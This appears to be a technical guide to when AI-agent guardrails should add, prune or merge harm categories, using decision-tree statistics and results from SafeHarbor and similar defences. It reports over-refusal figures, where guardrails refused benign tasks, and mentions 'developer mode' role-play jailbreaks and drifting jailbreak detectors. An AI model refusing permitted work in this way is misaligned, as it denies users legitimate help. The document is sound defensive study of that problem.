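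Matuszyk and colleagues also found an error in the margin. The true difference between two distinctions can be positive or negative, so its range is twice what Domingos and Hulten assumed, and the margin should double. In the simulation, doubling it cut the mistakes to 1,931 but raised the average number of examples before a split from 117 to 1,672. With the doubled margin, the company would need 649 examples to make the recipient split at the strictest setting, 49 more than it has.

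Rutkowski and colleagues instead replaced Hoeffding's inequality with McDiarmid's, which covers any quantity that can change only a little when one example changes. For two labels, their margin for information gain is

ε = C √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where C = 6(2 log₂(en) + log₂(2n)) + 2

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The extra factor C makes the margin ε very large. With the company's 600 actions and δ at one in ten million, ε is about 22 bits, but no lead can exceed 1 bit. The recipient split would need about 37 million examples to clear that margin.

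The Gini index, another measure of how mixed a group is, requires far fewer examples. It is the probability that two actions drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. Rutkowski and colleagues' factor for this index is a constant 8. The recipient leads the project code by 0.142 on the index, so about 25,500 examples are needed.

De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi found a further problem with using McDiarmid's inequality. It limits how far an estimate strays from its own average, but with a small sample that average can differ from the true value. Their margins also allow for this bias. The table applies each method to the recipient split, before any allowance for extra candidates or repeated checks.

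| Method | Examples needed, δ = 5% | Examples needed, δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, original margin | 31 | 163 |
| Information gain, doubled margin | 121 | 649 |
| Accuracy gain, doubled margin | 179 | 960 |
| Gini index, McDiarmid margin | 4,700 | 25,500 |
| Gini index, allowing for bias | 17,600 | 48,100 |
| Information gain, allowing for bias | 1.1 million | 5.7 million |
| Information gain, McDiarmid margin | 5.5 million | 37 million |

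The harm rates in the recipient split's two groups are 72% and 17%, a gap more than 13 times its standard error, so the larger figures do not make the split doubtful. The formulas have to hold for every possible pattern of data, so they require far more evidence than most real cases need.

De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi had to depart from their own theory for the same reason. In their experiments, they replaced the constant in the margin with a number tuned to the data, typically about 0.005, while their theorem for the Gini index has a constant of about 2.8. The resulting trees compared well with the alternatives, but the original guarantee no longer holds with a margin hundreds of times smaller. Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017), in *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*, similarly consider Hoeffding trees effective but "a purely heuristic procedure".

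The company can use the original formula as a rough guide to sample size, but it shouldn't read δ as the true error rate. Even a valid margin would show only that the software had picked the distinction that scores best on the chosen measure, not that the resulting verdicts were good.

### Checking whether a split changes any verdict

Matuszyk and colleagues proposed the accuracy gain in the table, which measures how many more actions the guardrail would judge correctly after a split. Unlike information gain, it is a simple average, so Hoeffding's inequality fits it much better. In their simulation, accuracy gain with the doubled margin made 22 mistakes in 100,000 decisions and needed 37 examples on average.

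If the company gives each group the verdict that is correct for most of its actions, the recipient split raises the number of correct verdicts from 360 to 470. The Friday split adds none, because most new-recipient actions are harmful both on Fridays and on other days, so the guardrail would block both groups with or without the split. This is a better reason to reject the Friday split than any sample-size formula, and a reviewer can check it in a minute.

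De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi object that accuracy gain generally performs poorly, because it scores a split at zero unless the new groups get different verdicts. For example, if leaks happen only when the recipient is new and the file is confidential, dividing messages by recipient might leave both groups mostly permitted. The split would then score zero, although it is a necessary step towards a good rule. In Matuszyk and colleagues' own test on census data, their tree had 37% fewer nodes than a standard Hoeffding tree but was less accurate, at 80.8% against 82.0%.

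The decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is, which Matuszyk and colleagues' method can take into account. Suppose the company considers a missed leak five times as bad as a false block. Allowing all 350 actions to known recipients would miss 60 leaks, which is as bad as 300 false blocks, while blocking them all would produce 290 false blocks. The guardrail should then block both groups, and even the recipient split would change no verdict. The split might still be useful for reporting, or as a step towards a narrower rule, but the company should state that purpose when it approves the split.

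### Many candidates and repeated checks

The calculations so far compare a leading distinction with one rival. Domingos and Hulten assumed that all the others were so far behind that they had a negligible chance of being the best. That assumption isn't safe for a guardrail that searches for distinctions. If it runs independent tests on 20 useless candidate distinctions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

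The standard remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide δ by the number of candidates. It requires few extra examples when the lead is large. With the original margin and δ at one in ten million, the recipient split needs 193 examples instead of 163 if there are 20 candidates, and 232 if there are 1,000. The Friday split would fail even the lenient chi-squared test, because 4.6% is far above the threshold for 20 candidates, which is 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%.

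Candidate categories are harder to count when a language model proposes them. The model may compare many patterns in the labelled cases and suggest only the one that fits best, so the log would show one candidate even though the search covered many more. The correction for the number of candidates can't account for unrecorded ones, so the company should test such a proposal on cases the model has not read.

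Checking the same candidate repeatedly creates a similar problem. If the company tests a useless distinction at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of actions, and adopts it as soon as it passes, the chance of adopting it at some point is about 19%. A Hoeffding tree also keeps checking until the lead is large enough. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) argues that all earlier guarantees for online trees hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. It derives a test that stays valid however often the software checks and whenever it stops. The test also covers streams that change over time and examples that depend on one another.

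The company could use a simpler but less efficient correction, giving the kth check a share of δ equal to 1/(k(k + 1)). The first check gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds δ. The twelfth monthly check gets 1/156, so under the original margin with δ at one in ten million, the recipient split would then need 213 examples instead of 163. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi build a similar allowance into their method, which becomes stricter as the tree gets deeper and the stream gets longer.

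### Repeated attacks and wrong labels

All the sample sizes in the table assume independent examples, but attack records are often not independent. AgentHarm's 440 harmful behaviours, for instance, come from only 110 base tasks. A lead of 0.223 bits would pass the original rule with 440 independent examples, where the margin is 0.135, but fail with 110, where the margin is 0.271. The same limitation applies when SafeHarbor rewrites attacks to disguise them. The rewritten versions train the guardrail on different wordings, but they are not additional incidents that support a category.

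The company should record which actions came from the same employee, attacker or incident. The more similar those actions are, the less evidence each one adds. If actions come in groups of four, and the labels within a group have a correlation of 0.5, then 600 actions estimate a harm rate about as precisely as 240 independent ones. The 2026 test for dependent streams can prevent false confidence about the data that arrived, but even with that test, four versions of one attack aren't evidence about attacks from other sources.

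Wrong labels also increase the number of examples needed. If reviewers mislabel 10% of actions at random, the recipient's expected gain falls from 0.229 bits to 0.142. Its lead over the project code falls to 0.138, so the original rule requires 423 examples instead of 163. The company could still justify the split, but by a much smaller margin.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because they can produce an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose reviewers tend to label an action harmful when they don't recognise the recipient. The recipient split would then look useful even if new recipients were no riskier than known ones, and more labels from the same reviewers would make the false result more convincing. To check for this, the company could have a second reviewer label a sample of the actions without seeing the recipient's history, then compare the two sets of labels.

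Reviewers have limited time, so it helps to collect labels where they could change a decision. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi tested a method that requests labels mainly in leaves where the majority verdict is still uncertain, and only occasionally elsewhere. On five public data sets, labelling a small fraction of the data typically came close to the accuracy of labelling all of it. The occasional checks also matter for a guardrail, because a leaf that looks settled may contain an unnoticed harm.

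### A practical test for a new category

With a few hundred reviewed actions, the company can avoid most of these formulas by using a permutation test:

1. List every candidate distinction, and compute the gain of the best one.
2. Shuffle the labels among the actions, so that any link between labels and distinctions is accidental. Keep the labels from one incident together.
3. Compute the gain of the best candidate again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
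4. Consider the split only if the real gain is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

Repeating the whole search in each shuffle accounts for both small samples and multiple candidates. With 600 independent actions and 20 yes-or-no candidates, the best gain in a shuffle would exceed 0.015 bits only about 1% of the time, so the recipient split, with a gain of 0.229 bits, would pass easily. The Friday split would fail, because with 250 actions, roughly 60% of shuffles would produce a gain at least as large.

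The company still has to decide how strict to be. Domingos and Hulten grew trees with thousands of nodes, where even a small error rate would produce many bad splits. For a guardrail with a few dozen candidate splits a year, the company could accept a false split rate of 0.1% per decision, adjusted for repeated checks. A split that passes should also change at least one verdict or have another stated purpose before the company tests it on held-out examples.

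### SafeHarbor's novelty score

Liu and colleagues call SafeHarbor's novelty score "Information Gain" and cite Domingos and Hulten as an inspiration, but the score uses no labels, so it doesn't measure information gain in the usual sense. The cases in SafeHarbor's clusters are also all harmful, so their label entropy is zero and no distinction among them could have any information gain.

The score instead measures how evenly the cases in a cluster are spread around its centre, which is the average of their embeddings. The software calculates it as follows:

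1. It measures how similar each case is to the centre.
2. It converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. More typical cases get larger shares, and a setting called the temperature determines how much larger.
3. It computes the entropy of these shares, H.
4. It adds the new case, computes the entropy again, and takes the increase as the gain.

The new case needs a gain above 0.7 to get its own leaf.

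A short derivation shows what this score rewards. Suppose the centre stays where it is, and the new case gets a share q. The old cases' shares all shrink by the factor 1 − q, so the new entropy is h(q) + (1 − q)H. Subtracting the old entropy gives

gain = h(q) − qH

The gain is largest when q = 1/(1 + 2^H), where it equals log₂(1 + 2^(−H)). It can exceed 0.7 only if H is below about 0.68 bits.

A cluster with one case has an entropy of zero, so a second case can pass the threshold. But two cases are always equally close to their own average, so their shares are equal and their entropy H is exactly 1 bit. Three shares can never have an entropy above log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, wherever the centre moves, so a third case can add at most 0.585 bits. By the printed formula, therefore, the third case in a cluster can never start a new leaf, however unusual it is. In a larger cluster, a new case could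 pass only if the existing shares were very uneven.

The formula also tends to give high scores to the wrong cases. In a cluster of ten equally typical cases, H is 3.32 bits. Adding a case that is just as typical gives it a share of 1/11 and a gain of 0.138 bits, the largest possible for a new case. A case very unlike the others has a share close to zero and almost no gain. With a fixed centre, the formula therefore gives the distant case the lower gain here, whereas Liu and colleagues interpret a high gain as a sign that a case is far from the centre.

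In a cluster of ten similar payroll file leaks, a less typical case, such as a leaked customer list, would score even lower than another payroll leak, so the software would merge it into the payroll rule. SafeHarbor partly protects against this by starting a new cluster for any case whose similarity to the nearest cluster is below 0.5, before it calculates the gain. The problem remains for unusual cases that are still similar enough to join.

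These conclusions follow from the printed formula, but the released code may calculate the score differently. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of around 0.6, which is above the limit for any cluster of two. Most clusters may have had only one case or very uneven shares, or the code may differ from the formula. Before relying on the score, a company should run the code on a few obviously typical and obviously unusual cases to see which score higher.

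Liu and colleagues chose both thresholds by trying several values. They judged the results mainly by the share of irrelevant rules and by how well the retrieved rules matched a request, which a language model rated from 1 to 5. When the similarity threshold was low, the software put different kinds of attack in the same cluster, and the search returned more irrelevant rules. When it was high, the software created too many small clusters. A similarity threshold of 0.5 gave the best match. They chose a gain threshold of 0.7 because it was slightly above the average gain. It also gave the best match with few irrelevant rules, while 0.9 let too few cases through.

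These tests support using these settings to find relevant rules in Liu and colleagues' data, but they don't measure whether each new leaf improves verdicts. Changing the temperature or the embedding model would mean choosing the gain threshold again.

A separate experiment shows why novelty alone doesn't justify growing a taxonomy. Liu and colleagues gradually added attack examples to SafeHarbor's tree, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, and tested it on AgentHarm. They left out the disguised attacks and the small network that scores risk. Between 250 and 1,000 examples, the tree improved, and refusals of benign requests fell from 19.3% to 8.0%. Between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, refusals of harmful requests rose only from 88.6% to 89.2%, while refusals of benign ones climbed back to 14.2%. A novelty score that ignores permitted actions could not have detected this rise in benign refusals.

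## Removing and merging categories that do not help

Some useless splits pass even strict tests, and a split that was once useful may stop being useful. The published algorithms for SafeHarbor (Liu et al.) and Self-Evolving Defense (Le et al.) can merge a new rule into an old one, but neither has a step for deleting rules. A company that wants a smaller tree has to prune it by removing distinctions that don't improve decisions enough to justify keeping them.

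### Why trees outgrow their usefulness

Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, tested whether pruning stops a tree from growing once extra data no longer improves accuracy. They tested five pruning methods on 19 public data sets, building trees from 5% to 100% of the training examples in steps of 5% and measuring accuracy on examples they had left out. They considered accuracy to have levelled off once the average of three neighbouring results came within 1% of the accuracy with all the data.

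With the default pruning in C4.5, accuracy levelled off early on 16 of the 19 data sets, but the trees for all 16 kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Trees built at the levelling-off point were 38% smaller on average than trees built from all the data, and the average loss of accuracy was under 0.2%. The smaller tree was more accurate on eight data sets and less accurate on the other eight. Three of the five pruning methods failed to prevent this kind of growth, and follow-up experiments found the same pattern in programs that learn lists of rules instead of trees.

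More examples give the software more chances to find accidental patterns, so a guardrail that keeps receiving cases will probably keep splitting categories. Growth can still be useful. Oates and Jensen cite earlier work on very large data sets in which trees built from all the data were larger and more accurate than trees built from half. Their own results count every error equally, so shrinking a tree could remove its only leaf for a rare leak and barely change average accuracy.

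Oates and Jensen examined ROBUST-C4.5, a method that discards suspect examples before building the final tree, and found that much of the reduction in tree size came from having fewer examples. Their experiments suggest comparing any cleaned-up training set with a random sample of the same size. Suppose the office company removes doubtful labels and its tree shrinks from 40 leaves to 25. If a tree built from as many randomly chosen actions as remain after the clean-up has 30 leaves, the smaller sample explains 10 of the 15 lost leaves, and the choice of which labels to remove explains the other five.

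### Reduced-error pruning

The simplest pruning method tests each split on examples that the software did not use to build the tree. Ross Quinlan, the computer scientist who developed C4.5, introduced it in 1987. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Grow the tree on one set of reviewed actions, and keep a second set for pruning.
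2. Send each pruning example down the tree, counting the harmful and permitted actions at every category on the way.
3. Starting at the bottom, compare the errors made by the branches below each split with the errors of a single leaf that gives the majority verdict.
4. If the single leaf makes no more errors than the branches, put it in their place.

Of all the trees that cutting can produce, the result is the most accurate on the pruning examples and the smallest with that accuracy. Another version of the method, with the same name, repeatedly cuts the split whose removal most improves accuracy. That version does not guarantee this result, so a company should check which one its software uses.

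The guarantee covers only the pruning examples, which may themselves be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the new-recipient branch contains ten useless leaves that allow messages, although the true harm rate in each is 72%. If five pruning examples reach each leaf, each has a 14% chance of receiving more permitted actions than harmful ones and so surviving pruning. The chance that at least one of the ten survives is 77%. With 25 pruning examples per leaf, that chance falls to 9%. The company is closer to the first case, because if it sets aside 150 of its 600 actions for pruning, about 62 will reach the new-recipient branch, or roughly six per leaf if the branch has ten leaves.

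One useless split that survives pruning also keeps every split above it in place, because the branches that contain it now make fewer errors than a single "block" leaf would. In their review of Oates and Jensen's later work, Elomaa and Kääriäinen explain that useless splits high in a tree persist because cutting the lower branches can only reduce the errors of the whole branch, while the errors of the single leaf that might replace it stay the same. They prove that the chance of removing a branch that fits pure noise has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as the branch grows. The company should therefore prune often, while useless branches are still small.

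### Cost-complexity pruning

A second method charges a price for every leaf. Leo Breiman and three fellow statisticians set it out in their 1984 book on classification and regression trees. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of a leaf. For each split, the software divides the reduction in the error rate by the number of leaves added. It cuts the split with the lowest saving per leaf, recalculates the rest, and repeats until every remaining split saves more than α.

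The recipient split cuts the company's errors from 240 to 130, leaving 70 false blocks and 60 missed harms. It adds one leaf, so the reduction is 110/600, or 0.183 per added leaf. The Friday split changes no verdicts, so pruning removes it at any positive penalty per leaf.

The software should remove the weakest split first, which here is the Friday split. If that split is still in place, the recipient split and everything below it add two leaves, with an average improvement of only 0.092 per leaf. At a penalty of 0.1 per leaf, the software would then wrongly remove the recipient split too.

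At a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a leaf has to prevent more than six errors in 600 actions to be kept. The usual way to choose the penalty is cross-validation. The company divides its actions into ten parts, grows and prunes a tree on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. It then picks the penalty with the lowest average error. If a language model writes the categories, it will write new ones in each of the ten rounds, so cross-validation tests the method of building trees, not the particular tree the company is using.

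A more cautious variant, which Oates and Jensen included in their tests, picks the smallest tree whose error rate is within one standard error of the best tree's. With 600 actions and an error rate of about 22%, one standard error is 1.7 percentage points, or 10 actions. This variant could therefore discard a group of leaves that together prevent nine errors, regardless of which errors those are.

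### Description-length pruning

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) instead treats a good tree as a short description of the data. Suppose the company wants to send the labels of all 600 actions to a colleague who already has the actions. It can send the labels alone, or first send a tree that makes them easier to describe. A split is worth keeping if it shortens the description of the labels by more bits than it takes to describe the split.

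In one simple code, the company sends the number of harmful actions in each leaf, and then a number that identifies which ones they are. For a leaf with n actions, of which k are harmful, this takes

log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions from n. The labels take 587 bits without a split and 453 bits with the recipient split, a saving of 134. With 20 candidate distinctions, it takes 4.3 bits to name the one chosen and 2 more to record the new shape of the tree, so the recipient split easily pays for itself. The Friday split saves 0.5 bits and costs 6.3.

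This method needs no separate pruning set, so it can use every reviewed action. In *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995) compared their version with three other pruning algorithms and found that theirs produced accurate, small trees quickly.

However, which categories survive can depend on the code, and there is no obvious code for categories written in ordinary language. If the company encoded each word of a 15-word definition separately, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the definition would take 199 bits, more than even the recipient split saves. A code that used 6 bits for every definition would not account for how many wordings the language model had considered.

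### What the theory guarantees

Unlike these three methods, the one in *A Fast, Bottom-Up Decision Tree Pruning Algorithm with Near-Optimal Generalization* (Kearns and Mansour, 1998) directly limits how often the pruned tree will be wrong on new cases. It also works upwards through the tree in a single pass. Kearns and Mansour prove a limit on how much worse the result can do on new cases than the best possible pruning of the same tree, even if the software uses the same examples to grow and prune the tree.

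| Method | Guarantee | Held-out examples needed for pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-error | Smallest of the most accurate prunings, on the pruning examples | A separate pruning set |
| Cost-complexity | Lowest total of training errors and leaf charges, at the chosen price | Cross-validation or a separate set, to choose the price |
| Description-length | Shortest description, under the chosen code | None |
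| Kearns and Mansour | Limited extra error on new cases, compared with the best pruning | None |

Whichever method the company uses, it needs further held-out examples to test the finished tree. A pruning set can't be used for this test, because the software has already used it to choose the tree.

Kearns and Mansour's guarantee is the most relevant for a guardrail, but it compares the pruned tree only with other prunings of the same tree. If the original tree has no test for whether a file is confidential, pruning cannot add one. Guarantees of this kind also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt.

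Cutting branches is also easier than rearranging them. A program can find the best set of cuts in polynomial time. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known, if the program may also lift a lower branch into its parent's place. The paper's method for this harder problem takes time that grows with D²ᵈ, where d is the number of features and D is the number of values each can have. That factor is 1,024 for five yes-or-no features and about 1.1 trillion for 20. A company can therefore use an exact algorithm for cuts, but it should treat any proposed rearrangement as one option among many.

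A system can also avoid pruning altogether. *Predicting Nearly as Well as the Best Pruning of a Decision Tree* describes a way to make predictions from the full tree that are provably not much worse than those of its best reasonably small pruning. This would suit a system that only needs accurate verdicts, but is less suitable for a guardrail whose operators want fewer rules to maintain, because every leaf stays.

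### Rare and severe harms

All these methods can remove a leaf that the company badly needs. Suppose that 5 of the 350 actions involving known recipients sent out a file of passwords, and that all five were harmful. A leaf for password files would block them and lower the error rate by 5/600, or about 0.008. If the penalty for each extra leaf is 0.01, the software prunes this one, and the guardrail allows these files to be sent again.

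The software has weighted a leaked password file no more heavily than a delayed invoice. If each such miss counts as 50 ordinary errors, the saving is 250/600, or 0.417, and the software keeps the leaf. Any weight above 1.2 would be enough to keep it.

Weights matter more when a leaf also contains permitted actions. Suppose the software can recognise only "files that may contain passwords", and 15 of the 20 actions in this leaf are permitted. With equal weights, the majority verdict is to allow all 20, so the leaf appears to save nothing. If a leaked password is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false block, allowing all 20 gives a weighted error of 250 and blocking them gives 15, so the leaf saves 0.392. The leaf is worth keeping at any weight above 4.2, so the company doesn't need to settle whether a leaked password is 20 or 50 times as bad as a false block.

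Large weights also magnify labeling mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks one of 40 ordinary messages as a password leak, that label outweighs the other 39, and the guardrail blocks all 40. A second reviewer should confirm any label that carries a large weight.

A weight can't help if the pruning set contains no examples of the harm. If the company sets aside a random quarter of its 600 actions for pruning, that quarter has a 24% chance of containing none of the five password cases. In that case, reduced-error pruning always removes the leaf, because removing it adds no errors on the pruning set. Elomaa and Kääriäinen note that Quinlan recognised this danger for rare cases in 1987. One password case in the pruning set would normally be enough to save the leaf, so the company should deliberately put some there.

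Elomaa and Kääriäinen also discuss "small disjuncts", which are rules that each cover only a few training examples. Together they account for few of the decisions but most of the errors, so they are natural targets for pruning, but removing all of them makes the remaining rules worse. This supports examining small leaves one at a time rather than deleting every leaf below a certain size.

Description-length pruning, by contrast, keeps or removes the password leaf depending on the number of candidate distinctions. Separating the five cases shortens the labels by 10.4 bits. Describing the split takes 6.3 bits with 20 candidates, so the method keeps the leaf, but 12.0 bits with 1,000 candidates, so the method removes it. This is a reasonable way to guard against splits that arise by luck, but it ignores how much damage a leaked password does.

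### Protected categories and different responses

The company may prefer to exempt some categories from pruning, because a law might require them or the harm might be so serious that the company wants a rule before the first incident. However, protecting a leaf in a tree also means keeping every split above it. To keep the password leaf where it is, the company would have to keep the recipient split, even if that split later became useless. A separate rule that the guardrail checks before it uses the tree would avoid this.

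Even if a rule is protected from deletion, the company should still count the false blocks it causes and narrow its wording if they become too frequent.

Other leaves don't change the verdict but are useful because they change the response. Suppose 50 of the 250 messages to new recipients contain personal data, and 40 of those 50 are harmful and need a report to the privacy officer. The guardrail blocks all 250 with or without a leaf for personal data, so the leaf prevents no verdict errors, and a pruning method that counts only those errors will remove it.

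The company can include the response in its error measure. Suppose a missed report counts as one error and a needless report as a tenth of one. Without the leaf, the policy with the lowest error is to report all 250 messages, and the 210 needless reports count as 21 errors. With the leaf, the guardrail reports 50 messages, and the 10 needless reports count as 1 error. The leaf reduces the error by 20/600, or 0.033, which is enough to keep it at a penalty of 0.01.

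If a category affects neither the verdict nor the response, and managers only want to count it, it doesn't need to be in the tree. The guardrail can attach it to each record as a tag, so the company can prune the tree without disrupting its reports.

### Merging

Pruning replaces the branches below one split with a single leaf. Two leaves in different parts of the tree may also do the same job, and merging them removes one leaf, with the same penalty per leaf as in pruning. Suppose one leaf covers payroll files, with 18 harmful actions out of 20, and another covers customer lists, with 26 out of 30. The guardrail blocks both groups, which produces 2 and 4 false blocks. A merged leaf also produces 6 errors, so merging adds none. If only 12 of the 30 customer-list actions were harmful, the guardrail would allow that group, and there would be 14 errors across the two leaves. A merged leaf would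 block everything and produce 20 errors. At a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the six extra errors would cancel the saving from having one fewer leaf.

This calculation assumes that the merged rule covers exactly the old cases, as "payroll files or customer lists" would. A language model is more likely to write a broader rule, such as "confidential business files", which also covers contracts and price lists. The 50 old cases include none of these, so the company should also test the new wording on permitted actions that were just outside both categories.

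Merging rules can keep a library small even if the system never deletes any. In Le and colleagues' tests, Self-Evolving Defense recorded 161 harmful tasks by customer-management agents and ended with 40 policies. For workflow agents, it recorded 234 harmful tasks and ended with 33 policies. A small library may still contain useless policies, and the system's statistics are a poor way to identify them.

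One of its policies, against requests to role-play as an unrestricted "developer mode", has a recorded success rate of 95% (289 of 303 uses). But only about 26% of attacks on this benchmark succeeded against the same model with no defence, so a policy that did nothing might still have a success rate of around 74%. By default, the system rewrites a policy if its success rate is below 40% after at least five uses, so it would probably leave a useless policy unchanged. To decide whether to prune a policy, the company needs to run the same cases with and without it.

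### Evidence from growing guardrails

The clearest sign that a guardrail's tree can grow too much comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues gradually added attack examples to SafeHarbor.

| Attack examples added | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.5% | 19.3% | 42.9% |
| 500 | 86.4% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 8.0% | 48.5% |
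| 1,500 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| 2,000 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 42.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that too many raw attack examples made the guardrail overcautious, but this conclusion rests on small numbers. All the refusal rates are consistent with a test of 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. If that is the size of the test, the guardrail refused one more harmful task and 11 more benign ones (25 instead of 14) after training on the second thousand examples. If the samples are independent, an increase in benign refusals that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

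The versions presumably faced the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many verdicts changed. If 11 benign tasks went from accepted to refused and none went the other way, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. If all 14 earlier refusals became acceptances and 25 other tasks became refusals, the probability is about 11%. The 1,000-example version is also the best of five results, so some of its advantage may be luck. The evidence for the earlier improvement, from 34 benign refusals to 14, is stronger.

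Even if the rise is real, the test doesn't show that the tree had too many categories. Liu and colleagues don't report how many leaves each version had. New attacks may have created useless leaves, which should be pruned. They may also have been merged into existing leaves and made those leaves' rules too broad, in which case the merges should be undone.

The type of example may matter more than the number. The complete SafeHarbor system, which also learned from disguised attacks, refused far fewer benign requests than the version that did not. If both versions drew on the full set of harmful examples, a large number of examples does not by itself make the guardrail overcautious.

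In Le and colleagues' comparison, SafeHarbor's losses in success rate on benign tasks were much larger, but they varied widely by task and model.

| Agent's work | Model | No defence | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer management | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.1% | 39.4% | 86.6% |
| Customer management | GLM-5.2 | 72.1% | 58.2% | 75.8% |
| Customer management | Kimi K3 | 88.5% | 70.3% | 88.2% |
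| Workflow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Workflow | GLM-5.2 | 92.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Workflow | Kimi K3 | 89.2% | 91.6% | 88.2% |
| Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.7% | 91.2% | 99.1% |
| Code | GLM-5.2 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Code | Kimi K3 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.6% |

SafeHarbor lowered the agent's performance on customer management by 48 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 14 with GLM-5.2 and 18 with Kimi K3. On the other two kinds of work, the largest drop was 8.5 points, and the agent did slightly better with SafeHarbor in three of the six cases.

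Overfitted categories could explain part of the loss, since Liu and colleagues built the tree from other data and its rules may not suit customer records. But Le and colleagues used the same released tree throughout, so the tree alone can't explain why the loss was more than three times as large with one model as with another. The models probably differ in how strictly they apply the rules. Le and colleagues also ran every defence with an extra check that could block an action before it happened, which may have interacted badly with SafeHarbor's rules. They did not test a smaller version of the tree, so their results don't show whether pruning helps.

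Le and colleagues compared growing and frozen versions of their own system on benign AgentHarm tasks, starting from 14 policies learned from the harmful ones. The agent scored 66.9% with no policies, 64.7% with the frozen library, and 63.1% when the library kept growing during the test. The judge's mistaken labels caused at least some of the extra loss with the growing library.

A company that freezes its library of rules to avoid false blocks may let more attacks through. In a run of adaptive attacks on GLM-5.2, 23.4% succeeded with no defence, 13.4% with a library that Le and colleagues froze after the first 100 target behaviours, and 9.4% with one that kept growing.

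A company could test whether its tree has too many categories by pruning a copy using held-out actions, both harmful and permitted, and comparing it with the original on a fresh set. The model, instructions and wording of the surviving rules should stay the same. If the copy makes fewer false blocks without missing more harmful actions, the extra categories were causing the false blocks. If the false blocks remain, the company should next check for rules that merging made too broad.

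## Telling a real change in threats from noise

Pruning relies on how a category performed on past cases, so it works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the office company's once-reliable rule for new recipients starts producing more false blocks. The rule may have been overfitted from the start, the company's work or its attackers may have changed, or this may just be an unusual month. These explanations call for different responses, and most don't require a new category.

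### Four kinds of change

*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, defines concept drift as a change over time in P(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For a guardrail, X is the agent's action and y is whether the action is harmful. The distribution has two parts:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) is how often each kind of action arrives, and P(y | X) is the chance that an action of that kind is harmful. A company that maintains a taxonomy needs a finer division than this, because the right response also depends on whether the harm is new to the guardrail.

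| Change | Example at the office company | Response | New harm category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | New clients make messages to new recipients routine | Recheck verdicts and thresholds | No, though a split may help |
| What counts as harmful | A new contract forbids sharing a client's files with subcontractors | Rewrite the rule and relabel old cases | No |
| New kind of harm | The agent agrees to contract terms that nobody approved | Write a rule for it | Yes |
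| Return of an old harm | Payroll fraud comes back every tax season | Keep or restore the old rule | No |

A change in the mix of messages can look like a change in what counts as harmful. In the company's records, 180 of the 250 messages to new recipients were harmful, or 72%. If 400 permitted messages to new clients are added, the share falls to 28% and a majority verdict switches from "block" to "allow", even though the original 250 messages are just as dangerous as before. The company should separate new addresses that are on its client register from those that aren't, and keep blocking messages to the latter.

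When the meaning of "harmful" changes, the company usually knows the date, because the change comes from a new contract or law. The main risk is leaving the old labels as they are. The company's records will then contain identical actions with opposite labels, and software that sorts them may use the date as the best way to separate them.

When an attacker hides a familiar harmful request in unfamiliar language, the guardrail needs examples of the disguise under the existing category rather than a new one. Adding a category for each disguise would create many categories with the same rule and split the incident count for a single harm among them.

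Some harms come back, which is a reason to archive pruned rules together with the cases behind them. If a company deletes its payroll rule in August because nothing has triggered it for months, it will have to relearn the rule from new incidents when the harm returns in spring.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

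Frequent retraining fixed most of this, even without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained the detector each week on its own predictions. With false blocks held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on true labels.

The result depends on drift being slow. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled from only 76 known prompts according to their popularity on a website, so much of the drift is attackers switching between known techniques. The method also assumes that a prompt's correct label never changes and that attackers don't adapt to the detector. It fails when a completely new technique appears, because the detector labels the attacks it misses as harmless and then learns from those labels.

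Malware detection shows how long the problem can last. Some malware generates new web addresses to contact its operators, and *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such addresses on data from successively later years. All three missed far more addresses as the gap between training and test data grew. Even models trained on 2023 data degraded within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly.

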